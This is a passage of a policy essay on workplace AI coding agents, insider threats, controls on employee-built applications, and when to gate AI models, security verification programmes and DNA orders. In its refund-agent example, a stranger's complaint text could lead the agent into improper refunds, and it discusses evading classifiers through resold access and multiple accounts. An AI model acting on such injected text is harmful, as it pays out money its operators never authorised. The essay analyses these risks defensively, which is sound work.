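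Many regulated companies objected to the 30-day rule. Anthropic's compromise is to store the logs in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's software looks for patterns and sends any warnings to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns the type and severity of an alert but doesn't see the content.

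| Terms | Checks each request | Checks for patterns across requests | Provider's staff can read content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
| Zero data retention | Yes | Hardly | Rarely |
| Logs under the customer's control | Yes | Yes | Only if the customer shares it |

Anthropic's compromise works only if someone at the customer reads the warnings. A large bank has a team for this, but at a firm of 30 people the warnings may go to the administrator whose activity triggered them. While introducing the system, Anthropic is also letting eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention. A company that chooses this option and keeps no logs of its own may give a malicious employee more privacy than a personal account would.

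### Harm by insiders

The employer's contribution is larger when the target is the employer itself, because only the company can grant access to its own systems.

In the earlier example, giving all 100 malicious employees software and knowledge raised the expected number of successes only to 2.5, because few of them had an account that could reach the target. If the company connected its agent to internal systems through the agent's own account, and this let 10% of those employees reach the target, the expected number would rise to 10. The company could avoid this increase by limiting the agent to the permissions of the employee using it.

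Even then, an agent can make forgotten access useful, as with the curious employee's index of open folders. Employees can also publish on the company network, where colleagues are likely to trust a page with an internal address.

Deliberate misuse by insiders is a small share of known breaches. Between October 2024 and November 2025, Verizon counted 766 such cases among 22,624 breaches, or 3.4%, compared with 1,750 caused by errors. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the 766, such as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33% and a grudge in 4%. Without the convenience cases, the share falls to about 1.4%. Where Verizon knew the insider's role, 54% of the insiders were ordinary users rather than developers, administrators or managers.

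These figures might not include the clerk's case, because Verizon counts a breach only when data reaches somebody who shouldn't have it, and wiping the stock records doesn't disclose any data.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) examined 7,490 insider incidents at 354 organisations and attributed 53% to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to stolen login details. The organisations had an average of 6.3 malicious incidents each. The study included only organisations that had already had a serious insider incident, so it can't show how common such incidents are.

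Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* reports that DTEX, the security company that sponsored the study, blames unapproved AI for the cost of negligence. The institute's own summary instead mentions unsecured devices, ignored policies and forgotten updates.

Neither Verizon nor Ponemon counts how many malicious insiders used AI, which is the most important gap in the evidence. Deliberate misuse fell from nearly 8% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 report to its present level while AI use at work grew quickly. That is mildly reassuring, but Verizon attributes some of the fall to changes in who supplies its data.

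In one recent case, access mattered far more than AI. The US Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man* (2026) describes twin brothers who worked for a company that hosted government data. The company fired both in an online meeting in February 2025 after discovering that one had a criminal record. Over the next few hours they deleted about 96 government databases, evidently using access the company hadn't yet cut off. The Justice Department also alleges that one brother asked an AI tool for help about a minute after deleting one of the databases. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015, so they had little need for AI to teach them how to do this.

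The obvious precaution is to end a person's access before telling them they have lost their job. Verizon also recommends checking the recent activity of any departing employee who had sensitive access, a simple step that has caught numerous breaches in its dataset. Companies with citizen developers also have to revoke any database keys used by applications the person built, because those keys can keep working after the company closes the person's account.

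### Unsafe applications

Workplace access probably matters most for unsafe applications. A hobbyist who builds an insecure form at home exposes whatever a few friends type into it, while an employee can fill the same form with customer lists or medical notes. A company licence also gives coding agents to people who would never have bought one, like the OpenAI lawyers and recruiters who hardly used Codex until their colleagues taught them.

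Some employees already build applications privately, on websites their employer has never checked, and an approved tool could make those applications safer. Suppose 100 employees each build one application this way, and 5% of the applications expose somebody's data, causing five leaks. The company then introduces an approved tool, and 80 of these employees switch to it, along with 320 people who haven't built applications before. The 20 who keep using private tools still cause one leak. To keep the total at five, the 400 people using the approved tool can cause only four, which means cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1%. If the approved tool only halves the failure rate, the total rises to 11.

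No published figures show which outcome is more common. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says that, in a study of 602 breaches, incidents involving unapproved AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. These incidents presumably involve people who pasted secrets into a chatbot as well as people who built something. Of the organisations with an AI-related incident, 92% lacked proper controls on access to AI. The summary gives no figure for organisations without an incident, so the 92% doesn't show that the controls would have helped.

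### How the controls work

Security staff can't inspect every application before anyone uses it. In *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding*, Zeltser, a security executive, argues that requiring approval before building doesn't work because employees build outside the usual process. He prefers safeguards built into the tools people already use.

The company can start by making every new application private. It gives employees a place to publish behind the company login, where only the maker can open a new application until they name the colleagues who need it. Like the platforms' private defaults, this prevents accidental publication, but makers can still leave out access checks.

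The company also needs an inventory of what each application does, what data it uses, where it runs and who is responsible for it. Zeltser doesn't expect employees to register their own work, so he recommends finding applications automatically, through network monitoring and reports from the approved platforms. When a maker changes jobs, the inventory prompts somebody to take over the application or shut it down. In IANS's *Easy-to-Build, Easy-to-Expose* (2026), the security expert Adrian Sanabria points out that if RedAccess could find companies' exposed applications from outside, so can the companies.

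Narrowly scoped credentials, such as a key that only lets the lunch form add orders, limit the damage when another control fails. Because the company issues the keys, they work wherever the application runs. They also restrain malicious insiders. Verizon found that restricting permissions helps against about 65% of 176 known techniques for gaining higher permissions or other people's login details, while security updates help against about 10%, though these figures don't reflect how often each technique is used in actual attacks.

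Automatic scanning should run whenever somebody publishes or changes an application, since few employees will start a scan themselves. A scanner is good at finding a password left in the code or a component with a known flaw. It is much worse at detecting a missing access check, the most common problem in Deng and colleagues' audit, because it has no record of who is supposed to see what. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, 2026) warns that telling an AI system to "be secure" is not enough, and recommends giving builders templates that are secure from the start. Employees who start from a template with a working login and access check are less likely to make mistakes in those parts.

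Human review is the slowest control, so the company should save it for the applications that need it. An application should get at least a quick look if it uses sensitive data, has an audience beyond the maker's team, or has permission to do something hard to undo, such as deleting records or spending money. Any one of these should be enough, because averaging them into a single score could let a dangerous application through just because it had only two users.

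If employees build 400 applications a year and each review takes five hours, reviewing all of them takes 2,000 hours, more than a full-time job. If the triggers select 40 for full review, the reviews take 200 hours. Some of the other 360 may still be unsafe, so the automatic controls have to cover every application.

### Three applications

| | Dashboard of public data | Leave tracker | Refund agent |
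|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Published figures | Health details | Orders and payments |
| Audience | The whole company | Staff and their managers | Customers |
| Actions | Reading | Adding and approving requests | Paying out money |
| Full human review | No | Yes | Yes |

A marketing analyst builds a dashboard that charts published industry figures. It starts out private, the scanner finds no passwords in it, and its only access key is for the public data source. Opening it to the whole company triggers a quick review, which confirms that it contains no confidential data, and it can go live the same day. If the analyst later adds a list of customers, the dashboard needs a new key, and requesting one triggers a full review. These controls don't check whether the charts are accurate.

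Suppose a payroll clerk builds a form for holiday requests with a box marked "reason", and people start writing about operations and miscarriages in it. The clerk never meant to collect health details, so a review that relied on the clerk's description of the data would miss them. The reviewer has to look at the form itself and consider what people are likely to enter.

The tracker should let employees read only their own requests and managers read only their team's. The reviewer can test this by creating two test employees, logging in as one and trying to open the other's request. The easiest improvement is to delete the box, since most managers only need the dates and the tracker can't leak details it doesn't collect. If the company needs to record sick leave, it should keep the details in its existing personnel system and show managers only that the person is away.

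A customer service manager builds an agent that reads complaints and issues refunds. This agent is the riskiest of the three, even if its code is perfect, because strangers write the text it acts on. Someone could write a complaint that gets it to refund an order that arrived safely, and an employee could use it to pay a friend.

The limits should therefore be in the payment system rather than in the agent's instructions, which the agent might misread or be persuaded to ignore. The agent's key could allow refunds only to the card used for the order, only up to the order's price and only up to a total of $1,000 a day. A person would handle any other refund. If the company takes three days to notice a problem, it can lose at most $3,000. Without the limits, a shop with 500 orders a day at $80 each could refund $40,000 a day. The manager who built the agent shouldn't be able to raise the limit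 alone, since that would remove the protection against insiders.

### Do bans push people to private accounts?

Employees may avoid all these controls by using private accounts, which the company can't monitor. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports a survey in which 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. BlackFog, a security company, cites another survey in which 45% of workers admitted knowingly using AI tools their employer had banned.

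There is still a reasonable case for a ban. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, a technology chief at Britain's NCSC wrote in March 2026 that AI-generated code poses intolerable risks for many organisations. But he expected people to adopt it anyway, and urged security staff to start addressing the risks.

The best available figures come from the 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* by Netskope, a company that sells software for monitoring and blocking AI tools. In a year, the share of workplace AI users with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, while the share using personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%. Company-managed accounts seem to draw people away from personal ones. But the total number of users tripled over the same year, so the number using personal accounts grew by about 80%. For every 100 users at the start, 78 used personal accounts. A year later there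 were 300 users, and 141 of them used personal accounts.

Netskope also found that 9% of users switched between personal and company accounts, up from 4%, which it takes as a sign that the approved tools lacked something people wanted. A slow review could also push people to personal accounts. If the marketing analyst has to wait three weeks for permission to chart public figures, they will probably build the next dashboard on a personal account.

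Blocking particular tools seems to work better than the objection suggests. The number of AI applications that Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Most of these organisations had other AI tools to offer, so the result is weak evidence about a total ban. Netskope also can't see what employees do on their own phones. A company could find out more by giving approved tools to randomly chosen departments first and comparing how much private use its monitoring detects there and in the departments still waiting, but nobody appears to have published such a trial.

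Employees who ignore the rules still need a credential from the company to connect a private application to the payroll database. Scoped credentials therefore protect the database from people who avoid every other control, but they do not stop employees from pasting anything they can already read into a private chatbot.

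## When restricting people, models or materials is justified

An employer can refuse to issue a database key, but it's up to AI developers, DNA suppliers and governments to decide what an AI model will do for people outside the company and who may order DNA. Gating means requiring a check before someone can use a tool or capability, obtain a material or publish something. The check might be an automatic filter on each request or an inspection of the person's passport.

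Every gate stops or delays some people who meant no harm, so it needs a justification. The case for a gate has five premises:

1. The harm is severe.
2. Access is the binding constraint, so some people would cause the harm with it but not without it.
3. No close substitute lies outside the gate.
4. The check separates harmful people or uses from legitimate ones with tolerable error.
5. The harm averted exceeds the cost to legitimate users and defenders.

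Restricting access to something that people can easily download elsewhere prevents almost no harm, however accurate the check. But a restriction can be justified even if its premises aren't all completely true. A check that catches only half of all attackers may be worth having if it prevents epidemics, but may not be worth the inconvenience if it only protects a system for booking meeting rooms.

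### The gates in use in 2026

The most common restriction on AI is refusal. Developers train models to turn down some requests, and classifiers block others. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative enough to block most cyber work, though anybody can still use those models to review code and repair known problems. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic blocks plainly harmful requests, such as developing ransomware, and refers people to a verification programme when they make riskier requests that defenders also make. There is little evidence of how many attacks refusals prevent. Refusals slowed people down in RAND's trial, but public models later solved all of the trial's exercises.

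Verification programmes loosen the safeguards for people who show who they are and what they do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware | Authorised attacks to test systems | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
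| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must provide evidence of their security work and confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. Every tier still prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data, and the company normally keeps records of what approved users do.

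Larger customers can limit Defense Access to their security staff, and Anthropic advises them not to give it to employees who don't need it. On the company's Team plan, however, it automatically covers every user, so a firm that applied for one security specialist would also loosen the safeguards for users such as payroll clerks.

OpenAI started its equivalent in February, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Individual applicants go through a government ID check and the kind of identity check banks use. Since September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber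 access*. Members without one revert to ordinary access. Neither company appears to have published how many malicious applicants it turns away or how many approved users misuse their access.

A stricter restriction is to release a model only to selected organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave such organisations Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) puts the number of organisations at about 40, while *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) puts it at about 50.

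Anthropic soon widened this access. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the company merged Glasswing with its verification programme in October. An individual with a paid plan, a passport and a plausible description of their security work can now apply to use a newer Mythos model, though with more restrictions than the original partners have.

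OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra specialised for security work, to a small group of approved customers on 5 November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to everyone in the more permissive of its two tiers for security professionals. Google's similar programme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without cyber safeguards.

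#### Government access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 invited AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the scheme is voluntary and the order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch.

In practice it may be closer to a licensing system, which is how Conner (2026) describes it in *The Many Open Questions*. Within days of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. By mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the organisation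 Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

Legal commentators disagree about what is wrong with the order. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the structure is sound but should be mandatory. A published, mandatory rule would address both objections. While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has prevented any harm.

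#### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers control access to a material rather than a model. Many large suppliers voluntarily screen orders by comparing them with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who is buying. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

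Nobody seems to have measured how many attackers screening has stopped. Attempts are so rare that even a perfect system might go years without catching anyone.

### How severe is the harm?

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives the model's cyber abilities its top rating, "Critical". In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. Some employees have accounts on their company's servers, which outsiders usually lack.

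A sceptic can reply that these laboratory results come from the company selling the model, and that the damage so far has been slight. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

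It may have, but the figure doesn't show that. Attackers would exploit very few of these flaws if the flaws were useless, or if the gate kept the best tools out of their hands while owners made repairs. The ability to take over a server is serious in either case. The sceptic can fairly say that a "Critical" rating applies to one model doing one kind of work, and is no reason to restrict an agent that builds holiday forms.

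### Would access make the difference?

People who want to do harm often lack something that restricting AI doesn't control. Nearly all the Active Site novices failed the core tasks even though no biology classifiers restricted their use of AI, and low-skill offenders could already get ready-made attack tools. If a lack of motive, laboratory skill or an account on the right system stops people from doing harm, blocking the AI only inconveniences everyone else.

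This objection is strong against restricting general advice, but it has two limits. A few people lack only what is restricted, and they matter more than the average novice. RAND's retest with a coding agent also suggests that what people lack changes as the tools improve.

A restriction can also create a constraint instead of preserving an existing one. A trained virologist may already have the skill, laboratory and time for a dangerous project, so DNA becomes an obstacle only when a supplier refuses the order. The case for this kind of restriction depends mainly on whether anyone can finish the project without the material, and little on what novices can do with a chatbot.

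### Open models and resold access

For most restrictions on AI, the third premise is the weakest. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The only effective way to restrict an open-weight model is not to publish it, so restricting a closed model mostly delays access to similar capabilities.

A gate prevents fewer successful attacks when attackers have a better substitute for the gated model. Suppose 100 attackers would each have a 5% chance of success with the gated model and a 1% chance without AI. If they have no substitute, a gate that keeps all of them out prevents four successful attacks. If they can download an open model that gives them a 2% chance, the gate prevents three. If a better open model raises the chance to 4%, the gate prevents only one, though legitimate users face the same checks as before.

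Delaying attackers' access to a model helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. If open models stayed six months behind restricted ones, attackers without access would always be working with six-month-old capabilities, and defenders could repair the flaws the next open model would find. Repairs aren't happening quickly enough for that. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's public record of flaws found in open-source software gained 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, but only 15 fixes. At that rate, most of these flaws will still be there when an open model can find them. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that restricting GPT-6 Cyber gives large companies a head start but leaves independent open-source developers exposed once similar models spread.

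Illicit resale is a separate problem, because it lets unapproved people use the gated model itself. The NCSC has seen attackers with access bought from illegal resellers. In such cases, the developer has checked the identity of the seller but not of the person using the model. Hardware passkeys make accounts harder to pass on, and so do Anthropic's rules, which require access keys to expire within seven days and eliminate them for Defense Access from 15 December. Usage records may reveal work that doesn't match what the applicant described. These measures raise the price of resold access, but they don't help much against an approved user who turns malicious.

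Substitutes don't rule out restricting a model, but they limit how long the restriction is justified. A developer that restricts a model should tell defenders what to do in the meantime, and should loosen the restriction when open models catch up. Keeping it as strict after that would mainly burden people who follow the rules.

### Telling attackers from defenders

A check for malicious users can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it flags someone. Suppose an AI company has 1 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its check catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

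The check catches 95 of the 100 malicious users (100 × 0.95). It also flags 9,999 innocent ones (999,900 × 0.01). Of the 10,094 flags, 95 are correct, or 0.9%. The company can't sensibly ban everyone it flags, because more than 99% of them are innocent. When very few people are malicious, even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct flags, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

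The company could check everyone it flags a second time. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 malicious users and 100 innocent ones remain flagged, so 47% of the flags are correct. But two checks tend to make the same mistakes. A security student whose homework looks like an attack to a classifier may look like an attacker to a human reviewer too. If the second check repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms, about 2,000 innocent users remain flagged and only 4% of the flags are correct.

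The other option is to check only users who ask for help with attack-like work. Suppose only 10,000 users ever do, and 80 of the malicious users are among them. The company would then flag 76 malicious users and 99 innocent ones.

| Check | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Correct flags | Malicious users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check on everybody | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5 |
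| Two independent checks | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| Two checks with shared mistakes | 90 | 2,000 | 4% | 10 |
| One check on attack-like requests | 76 | 99 | 43% | 24 |
| Two independent checks on attack-like requests | 72 | 1 | 99% | 28 |

Each reduction in false alarms also lets more malicious users through. The best row depends on how much damage a missed attacker can do and on what happens to people who are flagged. If they only have to show a passport, 9,999 false alarms may be acceptable. If an employee has to review each case for ten minutes, one check on everybody creates about 1,700 hours of review, and two independent checks reduce that to about 32 hours.

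The example counts each user once, but classifiers usually assess individual requests, and a coding agent makes many of them. If a classifier wrongly blocks one in 10,000 harmless requests, a user whose agent sends 1,000 such requests has about a 10% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each new account has an independent 5% chance of escaping the check, someone who opens ten has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. An identity check can't detect bad intentions, but it helps here by making it harder for one person to pose as ten.

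#### What should the check look for?

Checking someone's passport doesn't show what they intend to do. The warehouse clerk has a valid passport and could truthfully give his name and address. He might even qualify for Defense Access if he invented a convincing interest in security, though Anthropic's rules would still forbid him to wipe the stock records.

Skill is no better as a test, because it was only weakly related to risk among the accounts Anthropic banned. The number of attack techniques a person used was an equally weak guide (r = 0.27). What people asked the model to do seemed more informative. The 54 accounts that used AI to move between computers inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. But part of this difference comes from the scoring itself, which gives extra weight to such activities. A restriction triggered only by this activity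 would also have missed 94% of the banned accounts.

A security tester and an attacker may send the same request, but the tester has the system owner's permission. Checking permission is therefore more useful than checking character, and the strictest programmes partly work this way. Company teams that apply for Red Team Access must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope its users set. Both measures can be evaded, since an applicant can lie about having permission and a malicious user can set a malicious scope. But an investigator can check a claim of permission with the owner, and has no similar way to check a claim of good intentions.

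### What a gate costs defenders

Access restrictions can make people less safe if they stop defenders from repairing software. Anthropic acknowledges that even approved users may run into refusals for permitted work. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for rejecting an organisation that have little to do with its conduct, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. A hospital rejected because of its country's legal environment may need the model as much as one that is approved.

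Glasswing offers some evidence of what defenders do with privileged access. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings in its disclosure record, of which only 217 had been fixed.

The comparison is a little unfair, because people can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. Anthropic had published details of 7,349 findings, of which 5,276 remained after duplicates and withdrawn reports were removed. Software maintainers had received or fixed 5,083 of these, so the share fixed is about 4%. The record also seems incomplete, since VulnCheck found twice as many published flaws credited to Anthropic as the record lists as fixed. *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026) gives a much higher total of more than 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing, presumably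 because partners found many in their own software. That total doesn't show how many they repaired.

Even so, most of the known backlog remains. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The obstacle now is confirming and repairing flaws, and unpaid maintainers do much of that work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor.

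This weakens the claim that access restrictions are the main thing holding defenders back. If maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already get, giving everyone the model would add to the backlog without adding maintainers. Well-staffed projects seem to cope better. When researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser, its developer Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards, according to OpenAI. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans, and maintainers can apply for Defense Access as individuals, so they are not entirely excluded. They may need money and reviewers more than they need a less restricted model.

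How defenders' gains compare with attackers' is still unknown, and Sperisen and colleagues measured only attack.

#### A rough calculation

The five premises can be combined in one calculation. In the example of 100 malicious users, access to the model would make the difference for 10. Half of those 10 would find an adequate substitute, and the check would catch 95% of the rest. The gate would avert 4.75 attacks (100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.95).

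If each of the 9,999 false alarms costs an innocent user $50 in lost time, the gate costs about $500,000. It is worth having if the average attack it prevents would do more than about $105,000 of damage. With two independent checks, the gate prevents 4.5 attacks at a cost of about $5,000, so the break-even point falls to roughly $1,100 per attack.

These inputs are all invented, and $50 is much too low when the innocent user is a defender about to repair a hospital's network. The calculation is mainly useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who thinks 95% of attackers would find a substitute should expect a tenth of the benefit, and improving the check will not change their mind.

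### Three kinds of work

Pathogen work, autonomous intrusion and ordinary business software give different answers on almost every premise.

| | Pathogen work | Autonomous intrusion | Ordinary business software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Possibly catastrophic | Often serious, usually recoverable | Mostly minor |
| Does access make the difference? | Yes for materials, unclear for AI advice | Increasingly | Yes, but mostly for people who mean no harm |
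| Substitutes | Few for DNA, if all suppliers screen | Open models within months | Everywhere |
| Can a check tell people apart? | Fairly well | With difficulty | Hardly |
| Who bears the cost? | A small profession | Defenders | Nearly every employee |

#### Pathogen work

If the possible harm is severe enough, a restriction can be justified even if it will probably never stop anyone. For example, if an epidemic would kill a million people, a restriction that lowers its yearly probability by one in 100,000 saves an expected ten lives a year.

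The case for restriction is strongest for materials. An AI system can explain how to do an experiment, but it can't supply the DNA. Few people have a legitimate reason to order the sequences of the most dangerous organisms, and those who do generally work for institutions that a supplier can telephone. Screening orders therefore produces few false alarms, and they are easy to resolve. But if screening is voluntary, a buyer whom one supplier refuses can look for another that doesn't screen, which is a good argument for making it compulsory.

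The case for restricting AI advice is less certain. The Active Site result does not rule out a moderate benefit to novices, and the models have improved since. Refusing a narrow set of dangerous requests doesn't affect most people, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. Refusing to discuss biology at all would need stronger evidence, because it would hinder students, nurses and vaccine researchers every day. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place for all three tiers of its cyber programme, which makes sense because permission to test a bank's network doesn't show that someone needs help with biological viruses.

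#### Autonomous intrusion

Access to a capable agent increasingly determines whether a novice can attack computers, because the novice can delegate the work to it. The harm can be serious, but a company can usually restore its systems from backups. Open models reach similar capability within months, and very many people do similar work for legitimate reasons.

This supports temporary, graded restrictions on access. Everyone can use a model that reviews code and fixes flaws, people who confirm their identity can do more, and organisations that can show permission for their tests can do nearly everything. Anthropic and OpenAI roughly follow this pattern. Their restrictions would be easier to defend if the companies published their error rates, including how many legitimate applicants they reject, and if more of the head start were used for repairs.

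#### Ordinary business software

The argument for restricting access to the tools largely fails for the payroll clerk's holiday form. The clerk has no bad intentions, and a background check would pass nearly every employee who later leaks data by accident. An employee who is refused the tool can open a free account elsewhere or go back to a spreadsheet. The employer would also lose most of what it hoped to gain from the rollout.

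Some of these applications can still do real damage, and for them the employer should restrict specific actions rather than who may build. The clerk can still build under company controls that make new applications private, limit their keys and require a review before they handle health details. These controls also satisfy the third premise better than any restriction on AI models, because no open-weight model can substitute for the company's permission to read its payroll database.

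The same coding agent can build a holiday request form or attack a server, so neither an employer nor a developer can separate harmless uses from harmful ones just by deciding who gets the agent. An employer can give everyone the ordinary version, with its safeguards on, and reserve a version with looser safeguards for the few people who test its systems. If its subscription can't separate the two groups, the employer should put the testers on a different subscription.
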